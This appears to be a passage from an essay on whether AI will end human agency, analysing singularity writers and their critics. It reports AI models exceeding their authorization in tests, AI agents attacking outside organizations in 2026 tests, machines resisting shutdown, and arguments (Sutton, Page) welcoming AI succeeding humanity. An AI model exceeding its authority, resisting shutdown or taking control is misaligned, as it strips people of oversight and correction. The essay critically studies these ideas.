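OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the September incident, it announced a broader pause, covering other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably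 stayed within what it was authorized to do.

These decisions are direct evidence against the claim that AI development is already beyond human control. OpenAI found that its systems had exceeded their instructions, and it gave up time and probably revenue to deal with the problem. But it decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to continue, and its competitors were free to carry on.

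Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this weakness in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately agreed to let evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei wanted governments to regulate the pace, while Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. President Donald Trump rejected new rules and called fears about the technology "a hoax".

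Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. No system existed for verifying this. Anthropic noted that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company or country that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

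## What singularity writers say about the place of people

When OpenAI shelved a model that had exceeded its authority, the company assumed that people should decide what AI may do. Writers on the singularity have often doubted that people would keep that role, and a few have asked whether people are entitled to it. Most of these writers claim only part of what a phrase such as "the end of the human era" can suggest, which is that people will lose their jobs, their power and their value.

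### Telling the claims apart

Good forecast that human intelligence "would be left far behind" by machines. This is a claim about ability, and it leaves open who would work, who would govern and who would matter.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) made a redundancy claim when he looked forward to "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". The retired humans he describes do not work, but they can still vote.

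*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Yorick Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing that is harder to classify. Turing supposed that people might keep more intelligent machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He was making a performance claim and setting the power claim aside. The humbling need not be a worth claim, because a chess champion who loses to a computer can feel humbled without mattering any less.

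### Good's change of mind

Six years before his 1965 paper, Good (1959) predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people would hand every problem of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought it important to give them the aim of serving people. Choosing that aim would be the one very large decision left to people, and they would have to get it right at the start.

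Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Machines would offer political and economic advice, partly to deal with overpopulation and unemployment that the machines had caused. Good joked that people would accept the advice if it was sensible and came in sufficiently impressive boxes. Robots would take their orders from people, and the United Nations would eventually control a single machine to prevent conflict between rival machines.

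A few lines later, however, Good imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves together, which he called a possible route to world government. In his scenario, neither government has any part in the decision. Good's tone is playful, but he went from machines that advise to machines that settle the Cold War without explaining why people would let them.

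By 1998, when he was 82, Good no longer expected people to stay in charge. He wrote some biographical notes that year for an award ceremony, but nobody read them out. According to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, his former assistant later gave a copy to the writer James Barrat. Good had opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In the notes, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. The notes do not withdraw his forecast of what machines would be able to do.

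### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vinge predicts in his abstract that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended". This could mean that people die out, lose control, or merely stop being the most intelligent creatures. Vinge took all three possibilities seriously.

Vinge made two comparisons with animals. He wrote that the coming era would be as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". This comparison is about ability, because people can test a plan in their heads while most animals have to wait for natural selection. The second is about power, because when he asked how bad the new era might be, he told readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. A difference in ability does not establish a difference in power, but Vinge argued separately that people would lose power because competition would push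 them to build machines without safe restrictions.

He also claimed that as the singularity approached, automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, until only "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity" did truly productive work.

Vinge feared extinction less than the possibility that superhuman minds would use minds of roughly human ability as components. Some of these might only process signals, while others might be very like people but so devoted to one task that we would consider them mentally ill. In response, he offered a rule he remembered from Good, which was to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge found the rule wonderful but could not say why a superior being would benefit from following it. Although people are the "inferiors" in this rule, it would be pointless unless the less intelligent still mattered, so it is evidence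 against reading his paper as a claim that people would lose their worth.

Vinge believed that nobody could prevent the singularity, but he thought people were free to set its initial conditions, as someone starting an avalanche can choose where to push. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors. He admitted that in a world of benevolent gods, he might wish to become one. People who chose to stay as they were might receive kind treatment, and perhaps even "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

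That last suggestion is more troubling than Vinge made it sound. The people who stayed behind would give orders and see the machines carry them out, so the machines would be tools by most outward tests, but they would decide which orders to obey. Vinge also saw a problem with joining the gods. He thought a mind had to keep growing to live for thousands of years without repeating itself, and he doubted that the result would feel much kinship with the person it had once been.

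### Moravec's heirs and pensioners

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described a future in which the human race had been "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". Once machines could perform every essential human function, including building and improving themselves, our DNA would be "out of a job". With this joke, Moravec conflates being made redundant with being swept away, but redundancy alone would not sweep people away.

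In his 1994 paper, Moravec describes the missing stage and treats people much more kindly. At first, robots take over farming and manufacturing while people earn their living by entertaining and looking after one another. Moravec saw a flaw in this economy. Hairdressers need customers who earn money elsewhere, and robots don't buy haircuts. Money would accumulate with the owners of the robots until, in the extreme case, warehouses were full of goods that nobody could afford.

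Hans Moravec expected the majority to vote for a remedy. Taxes on robot companies would pay for pensions, and the government would keep lowering the retirement age. He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that the retirement age could eventually fall to birth.

Although these pensioners do no necessary work, they run the country. Fully automated companies may own property and make contracts, but they cannot vote. Voters set their taxes, and consumers decide which of them earn enough to survive. The companies' software contains something like the whole of corporate law, so they have no wish to cheat, and law-abiding companies join forces against any that break the law. Moravec had few qualms about keeping "even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role. This is a long way from the worth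 claim, since humans hold all the political rights even though the machines are more intelligent.

The voters might not understand what they were voting on. Moravec expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of their built-in laws, and people would then have to adjust those laws. Someone would first have to notice that a superhuman company had found a loophole, and the obvious candidates are other superhuman companies. Voters would keep the right to correct mistakes but would depend on machines to point them out.

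In Moravec's scenario, people could also leave Earth. Anyone who wanted to exceed broad human limits would have to give up their pension, their vote, their legal standing as a human being and their home on Earth, in return for enough money to settle in space. Former humans and stray companies would redesign themselves freely there, and others would take the materials and useful thoughts of those that fell behind. Moravec thought this might be a routine fate for people who "dally too long on slow Earth" before they leave. He suggested that companies on Earth might have to organize a planetary defence. If it failed, the people still on Earth would have little control over what happened, even with their votes.

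### Kurzweil and the people who do not merge

Moravec said it depended on your point of view whether humanity would have produced a successor or transformed itself. Kurzweil firmly chose transformation. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he promised that "We will gain power over our fates," the opposite of the power claim. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the same dates and describes how tiny devices in the brain might connect it to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. In his view, machines will outdo only people who have not joined with them. He expects automation to eliminate many occupations, but also expects greater wealth and new kinds of work to make up for the loss.

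How much agency this leaves depends on who counts as "we". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that by 2099 people who do not use neural implants would be "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues with those who do". Someone could still refuse an implant, but that would be a weak sort of choice, rather like being free not to learn to read, because she would then be unable to take part in most of the discussions that shaped her world.

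Even when people merge with machines, their human part may not decide very much. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that by the end of the century, the non-biological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind. If so, a person's biological brain would contribute almost nothing to her thinking. Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern, which survives gradual change as a body survives the replacement of its cells. On that view she has grown, but someone who identifies with her brain might conclude that a machine had slowly replaced her.

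### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers defined AI++ as artificial intelligence as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He used the comparison only to set a level of intelligence, not to suggest that AI++ would treat people as we treat mice. He discussed the place of people separately, and saw four options for them: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

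Under isolation, people and machines would have little contact, and one or both might live in a virtual world. Chalmers thought many people would dislike being cut off from progress elsewhere. But isolation may be the best option for human agency as we know it, because an isolated society could make its own laws, run its own experiments and correct its own mistakes, as long as the machines continued to leave it alone.

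In the outcome Chalmers calls inferiority, people share a world with the machines as lesser beings. He doubted that this would work, since machines would probably think far faster than people, and he feared that it would "greatly diminish the significance of our lives". He allowed that it might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

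Chalmers therefore preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or by copying them into computers and enhancing the copies. To keep up in the long run, they would probably have to give up their biological brains. Whether anybody survives this depends on whether the copy is conscious and whether it is the same person. Chalmers thought that a sufficiently exact copy would be conscious, but he described the two questions as among the hardest in philosophy. They matter for agency because if the copy is somebody else, integration would amount to human extinction.

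Chalmers also came closer than the other writers to spelling out the worth claim. He distinguished what is good for us from what is good from a neutral standpoint. He wrote that replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us, but that there is a case that it would be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He did not say that it does. That premise would also make a brilliant person's life more valuable than an average person's. Few people who find the premise plausible for machines would accept it among humans.

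Chalmers thought the outcome would depend mainly on what the first machines valued. If they valued scientific progress and were neutral about people, people could not expect to survive in the long run, even if the machines were not hostile. He suggested giving the first generation human values as well as we can, then letting those machines decide how to pass them on. People would make the first choice and have to trust the machines with later ones, as in Good's 1959 paper.

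### Those who welcome a successor

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, welcomes the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. In *The future of AI*, he describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should meet it with courage and pride. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he repeated this view in Shanghai that year and recommended "decentralized cooperation" between people and AI instead of a single common purpose.

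He does not want every machine to be free. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports a 2023 talk in which Sutton excluded self-driving cars, for example, but said that some advanced systems might be more like citizens than tools. He thought it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who was on stage with him, said there was virtually no historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. (Hunters killed the last known great auks in 1844.)

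Sutton also argues that the succession is inevitable. He reasons that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will in time gain resources and power. The last step needs more support than he gives it. Parliaments are not made up of the most intelligent people in their countries, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where it was dropped. The step is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between people and chimpanzees, but people, unlike chimpanzees, write the software that would surpass them.

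The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Sutton about this in a 2025 interview. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over atomic bombs or governments. (Daniel Faggella's earlier interview with him is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, after the same idea.) Sutton added that he was open to change because humanity's record was far from perfect. Patel answered that someone unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Sutton then advised people to work towards goals they can control, in their own lives and families, and to avoid feeling entitled to the future because they were here first. Patel compared making AI to bringing up children, saying that parents should not dictate their children's careers but can encourage them to be honest.

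Sutton then suggested that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable. If most people voted against a succession, either their refusal would stop it, so it was not inevitable, or it would go ahead against their will.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party in which Page told Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in evolution. Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who treats certain beings as inferior because they are made of silicon. Musk has often told the story too, but Tegmark is the better witness because Musk was part of the argument and later became Page's business rival.

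Sutton and Page reject any special right of people to remain in charge, but neither's remark amounts to the worth claim. Someone can deny that belonging to the human species makes a being matter more without thinking that intelligence does. Philosophers who object to speciesism on behalf of animals, for example, usually appeal to the capacity to suffer, and a pig can suffer without being clever.

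Sutton and Moravec compare AI to offspring. Moravec told *Wired* in 1995 that people could build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions", as Elon University records. The comparison makes succession sound natural because most parents hope their children will outdo them, but parents do not usually expect their children's success to depend on other people's children having no future.

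### Those who want people to stay in charge

Bostrom is as confident as Sutton that machines will surpass people, but he draws the opposite practical conclusion. In *Superintelligence*, he points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. Vinge relies on the comparison, but Bostrom also argues that a machine could combine high intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. He adds that people have an advantage gorillas never had, because we get to build the machines.

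Bostrom rejects the claim that intelligence and economic output have worth in themselves. He describes a possible future, which he calls a "Disneyland without children," where technology is astonishing but no conscious beings are left to enjoy it. He thinks intelligence and economic output would be worth nothing there.

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if everything went well. Machines might first make paid work unnecessary, and then do the same to much of what people do in their free time. A father who teaches his daughter to read so that she reads well would have to admit that a machine could teach her better, though he could still teach her because they both enjoy it. People in this future would keep their rights and comforts but have fewer goals that require them to do anything themselves.

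Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute saw the danger in AI that was indifferent to people rather than hostile, because it might use the scarce resources they need to live for something else. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. They expect people to have no agency once such a machine exists. But they treat this outcome as avoidable, and their proposal depends on governments being able to stop AI companies in time, which Vinge thought impossible.

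### Altman and Hoffman

Altman wrote in a 2025 post that ChatGPT was, in some sense, already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. Yet he expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear but that people would find new ones, partly because they care much more about other people than about machines. He thought a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would regard many of today's jobs as fake, and he hoped that future jobs would look equally fake to us.

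He also wanted society to decide on broad limits for AI, and did not want any person, company or country to have too much control over superintelligence. This would leave people with a great deal of agency, as long as developers first solve the problem of making AI do what people want over the long term. The post gives little detail on how society would choose the limits or make the companies follow them. Its opening metaphor of passing an event horizon also suggests that people can no longer limit what happens next.

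Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, is even more optimistic. In *Superagency*, a 2025 book written with Greg Beato, he defines human agency as the ability to make independent choices, act on them and influence our own lives, and he expects AI to increase it. He compares AI to satellite navigation, which lets drivers find their way in unfamiliar places. He also believes that when enough people use AI, the benefits will reach people who do not, just as a doctor with a car can visit a patient without one.

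Satellite navigation is a tool in the same sense as Karnofsky's Google Maps, and a driver soon notices if she has arrived at the wrong place. The example is less useful for cases in which the machine also advises on where to go. Hoffman's definition leaves out the ability to judge and correct the result, which is the part of agency that more capable machines seem most likely to weaken. His argument also does not depend on superintelligence, so he only partly answers the writers who expect it.

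### Which claims are common

The table leaves out Page, whose view is known only second-hand, and counts Yudkowsky and Soares as one.

| Writer | Will most human work become unnecessary? | Will people lose power? | What could people still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, to 1965 | Yes | Not if the machine serves them | The machine's aim |
| Good, 1998 | Not discussed | Yes | Perhaps nothing |
| Vinge | Yes | Yes | How the change begins |
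| Moravec, 1988 | Yes | Yes | The direction of change, for a while |
| Moravec, 1994 | Yes | Not on Earth | Taxes, laws, what to buy, whether to leave |
| Kurzweil | Only in part | Not if they merge | Much if they merge, little if they do not |
| Chalmers | Hardly discussed | Possibly | It depends on which of the four options comes about |
| Sutton | Hardly discussed | Yes | Their own local goals |
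| Bostrom | Possibly | Yes, unless they prevent it | The first machine's goals |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Hardly discussed | Yes, unless they prevent it | Whether to build it |
| Altman | Only in part | No | Limits on AI, and how to use it |
| Hoffman | No | No | More than they can today |

Nine of the ten writers claim that machines will far surpass unaided people at nearly everything, which is the strong form of the performance claim. The argument of the tenth, Hoffman, does not depend on it. Only Good, Vinge and Moravec forecast outright that most human work will become unnecessary. Four of the ten have said at some time that people will lose power whatever they do, though two of them, Good and Moravec, have also described futures in which people keep it. None of the ten asserts the worth claim, but Chalmers states a premise from which it would follow.

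These well-known texts were selected because they deal with the place of people, so the counts do not show how common each view is among singularity writers. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, someone who hears contempt in Moravec's phrase "original-model human race" might put him closer to the worth claim.

Four of the ten writers move at least once from one claim to another without giving a reason. Good does this with his summit conference, Vinge with his rabbits, Moravec with his remark about DNA being out of a job, and Sutton in the last step of his argument. Good and Sutton move from a claim about ability to one about power, which is the step that human agency depends on.

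In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, Gregory Stock jokingly imagines a superintelligence that secretly wants human servants. It would have people build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths and connect AI to their weapons. He points out that people are already doing these things. Stock does not believe that AI will destroy humanity, and his comparison shows well how much effort now goes into AI. But the people who build data centres work for companies that hope to make money from them. They would be AI's servants only if the machines, rather than the companies, could decide what to build next.

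## Critics who say the idea ranks people as inferior, and the replies

Many critics find the idea of the singularity demeaning because it seems to depend on ranking minds from lowest to highest, although none of the best-known singularity writers claims outright that people matter less than machines. Some critics object that nobody can make such a ranking, and others point to what rulers have done with similar rankings. Critics also dislike comparing people with machines and being told that nobody can stop the singularity.

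### One scale for every mind

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a graph on which intelligence rises along a single line, from small animals to geniuses. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, compared this to measuring loudness in decibels. On such a scale, it is easy to imagine turning intelligence up beyond the level of a genius. One of his counterexamples is the squirrel, which can remember where it buried thousands of acorns but is not cleverer than a person. On his blog, The Technium, he wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

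Klainerman similarly argues that standard intelligence tests do not measure the ability to choose a worthwhile goal, keep working at it, and judge when to change direction or give up. Nor do they measure the ability to notice the limits of a problem and invent a concept that goes beyond them. For example, Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Yet Galois would score far below Abel for this work on a test that counted only the famous problems a mathematician had settled.

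Klainerman adds that people think with bodies that feel hunger, pain and fear. AI systems learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them.

These are good reasons to distrust any single test score, but most of what he describes are further abilities, and a machine could be better or worse than people at each. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers answered similar objections about understanding, embodiment and culture. He argued that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers can give a machine a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate a whole environment for it. Klainerman doubts that sensors and mechanical limbs would reproduce what a body contributes to thought. He also rejects a prediction by Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and will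 produce insightful definitions as well as proofs. Events could show which of them is right, so Klainerman and Tsimerman disagree about what machines will do, not about whether anyone can compare machines with people.

Superintelligence does not require a single scale either, because someone could check each domain separately to see whether a machine does much better than people. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for a person and a machine on three tasks, before and after engineers improve the machine.

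| | Person | Machine | Same machine, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 60 | 92 | 92 |
| Diagnosing illness | 68 | 76 | 76 |
| Comforting a frightened child | 88 | 36 | 96 |
| Average, all tasks counting equally | 72 | 68 | 88 |
| Average, theorems counting for half | 69 | 74 | 89 |

Before the improvement, which of the two is more intelligent depends on how the tasks are weighted. The person is ahead if the tasks count equally, and the machine is ahead if theorems count for half. Kelly had this case in mind, and AI systems in 2026 still resembled it, since they produced proofs of old conjectures but did badly at open-ended research. After the improvement, the machine is ahead on all three tasks, so it is ahead under any weighting.

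To rank the person against the unimproved machine, somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do this for every possible task at once. (Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

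Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything the agent can interact with, such as a chess opponent or a slot machine, and it sends back observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit.

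Simple environments therefore count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If people taking an intelligence test are asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, they are expected to answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but examiners would mark 58 wrong. The weighting likewise gives higher scores to agents that usually assume simple patterns.

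They also strongly affect the ranking. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very well at chess, but chess is fairly complex and Deep Blue could do nothing else, so it ranks below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off in the past and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter consider this reasonable because they want to measure generality, but anyone who cared mainly about chess would reverse the order.

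Other researchers dispute the weights given to different environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 bits or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with making good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

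The most damaging criticism came partly from Hutter himself. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to run it. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits. Each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so a change of 20 bits can make an environment count a million times more, even though a fixed difference hardly matters for many other purposes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of language brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In such a language, a very short program describes a world that permanently punishes any departure from that agent's behaviour. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

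They also proved that no agent can match another in every possible environment and beat it in some. For any agent, there is a world that rewards exactly what it does and punishes what its rival does. So although the improved machine is ahead of people on all three tasks in the table, no machine could be ahead on every logically possible task. But most of the worlds that would favour people are absurd, and a machine could still be ahead at everything people actually want done.

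Chalmers's restated argument avoids the problem of weights because it needs only one ability that amplifies itself and another that people care about. He calls an ability, such as programming, self-amplifying if it meets two conditions. First, people can create a system with more of the ability than they have. Second, if one system has more of the ability than another, the best system it could create exceeds the best the other could create by at least the same proportion. Suppose people could create a system 10% better at programming than they are. That system could create one at least 10% better again, and after 49 such steps programming ability would have grown a hundredfold.

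Let H be the second ability, say working out the causes of diseases. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. He also allows G to produce H indirectly, since a superb programmer that knew nothing about diseases might still build a system that knew about them. However, the link between G and H can be very weak. If H doubled each time G grew a hundredfold, H would only have doubled after the 49 steps, and it would need about 320 steps to grow a hundredfold.

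This version avoids Kelly's objection because it never compares whole minds. But it does not address his separate point that intelligence is only one factor in progress. That point is a general form of the argument that shortages of chips and experiments could stop an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried instead that any measure of intelligence people devised would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter to them. That seems right, but if people choose the tasks because they want them done, a machine's high score shows that it is good at serving human purposes, not that it matters more than the people who have those purposes.

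### Ranking minds and ruling people

In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded" partly on the basis of an intelligence test. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave argues that these cases belong to a much longer history, in which dominant groups used the idea of intelligence to justify men's rule over women and colonizers' rule over the colonized. He traced the high value that societies put on thinking back to Plato and Aristotle in a talk reported by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

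Cave thinks this history also affects what people expect of AI. Someone who has learned that the cleverest deserve to rule will naturally see a machine cleverer than everyone as a future ruler. On this view, the people with most reason to fear such a machine are those who have always been ranked as the cleverest.

In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the thinking behind seven movements to twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for the movements, which include transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability remain widespread in the movement to build general AI, and that the movement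 harms marginalized groups and concentrates power as a result.

Some of the texts do support the connection. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, by which he meant that less intelligent people might have more children. He treated this as a possible threat to civilization, though he thought other developments would make it irrelevant long before it had any effect.

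An idea can have shameful origins and still be true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also invented regression, a statistical method that medical researchers use without sharing his views. Whether automated research would speed itself up depends on algorithms and chips, not on the history of intelligence testing. Cave does not seem to regard that history as a refutation either. In *AI vs IQ*, a book review, he writes that he "used to be a sceptic" about the singularity, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around it.

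The history is more relevant to the step from intelligence to power. When people have long used a belief to justify their own position, they may not notice that it needs an argument. Good and Sutton both moved from what machines could do to what machines would control without arguing for that step. Vinge and Bostrom did give arguments, about competition between developers and about what a machine would need to reach its goals. Neither argument depends on the more intelligent having a right to rule, so Cave's criticism does not refute them.

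Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that nobody can properly test a general AI system for safety because nobody can list everything it is for. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for well-defined tasks, which is close to Drexler's idea of separate services. The break-ins of 2026 give their argument some support, because AI agents attacked outside organizations during tests their developers had meant to be safe.

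James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in his December 2025 essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* that the companies building AI gain when people believe superintelligence is coming. Investors can overlook the lack of a steady path to profit if the companies are working on humanity's last invention, and the companies can present themselves as its only responsible guardians if it might kill everyone. He says politicians then neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements a computer directs and times, and poorly paid moderators who watch scenes of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them out.

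Some of his evidence is weak. He credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would improve their own design, but Ulam's account of their conversation does not mention such machines. He also treats a 2023 US executive order, which placed its strictest duties on very powerful models, as still in force, although President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence, so the profits of AI companies cannot explain why they believe in it.

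His best evidence concerns who makes the decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman because it did not think he had been candid. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire them and Altman. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. The board's job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' interests. Its defeat suggests that a company's formal controls may not hold when they threaten the people who pay for its work, though it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible.

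As remedies, O'Sullivan proposes giving workers a say in how software manages them, putting some computing resources under public or cooperative control, and giving citizens' assemblies real authority over uses such as facial recognition. He points to organizations that already govern data collectively, such as the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada. Such measures would increase people's agency whether or not a superintelligence ever arrived, although most are too local to control one.

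### People as machines that work badly

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Although his secretary had watched him work on it for months, she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum asked how these psychiatrists saw their own work if they thought such a crude imitation could replace it. He feared that people were coming to think of themselves as machines.

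Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that when a machine seems intelligent, we cannot always tell whether the machine has improved or we have lowered our standards. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror because it reflects patterns in what people have already written and done. She worries that people will mistake the reflection for a mind and then expect no more of themselves than they see in it. She has also criticized calling a machine "superhuman" for outperforming people at certain tasks. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a standard that does not count a father's care for his sick child.

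Margaryan cites the journalist Mark O'Connell, who studied transhumanist communities and found that their members saw people as imperfect machines in need of improvement. The description fits Moravec, who wrote of the "original-model human race" and described human DNA as "out of a job".

The criticism fits Chalmers much less well, even though one of his main arguments begins with the premise that the brain is a machine. He means only that the brain is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, which he thinks is also true of every other organ. A machine can work badly only relative to its purpose. A calculator that makes arithmetic mistakes is defective because it was built to do arithmetic, and people were not built for that purpose.

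Chalmers also avoids claiming that machines would understand or feel anything. For this argument, he defines intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not conscious. (He is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical.) This defends the forecast well, but it also means that a high score for intelligence, in his sense, does not show whether a machine is conscious. Weizenbaum and Vallor are right to object when people use the same kind of measure to decide how to treat a patient or how much a person is worth, but the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on using it this way.

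Describing software as an agent can also shift the blame for what it does. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs, whom Margaryan also cites, argues that when agency seems to pass from people to machines, it really passes to those who design and control the machines. Weizenbaum gave an example from the Vietnam War. The Pentagon programmed its computers to turn true reports of secret bombing raids on Cambodia into false ones. When this came out, the most senior US military officer complained that people had become slaves to the computers.

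In a more recent and much less harmful case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When the airline refused to pay, he took it to a tribunal in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's 2024 decision, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

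Talk of independent machines can also hide the people whose work those machines depend on. Lanier pointed out in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that translation software relies on huge numbers of translations by people, who are neither credited nor paid for this use. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as collective systems that regulate themselves. His view exposes a gap in Good's definition, because an ultraintelligent machine could surpass every individual, as the definition requires, and still be far less capable than a whole society.

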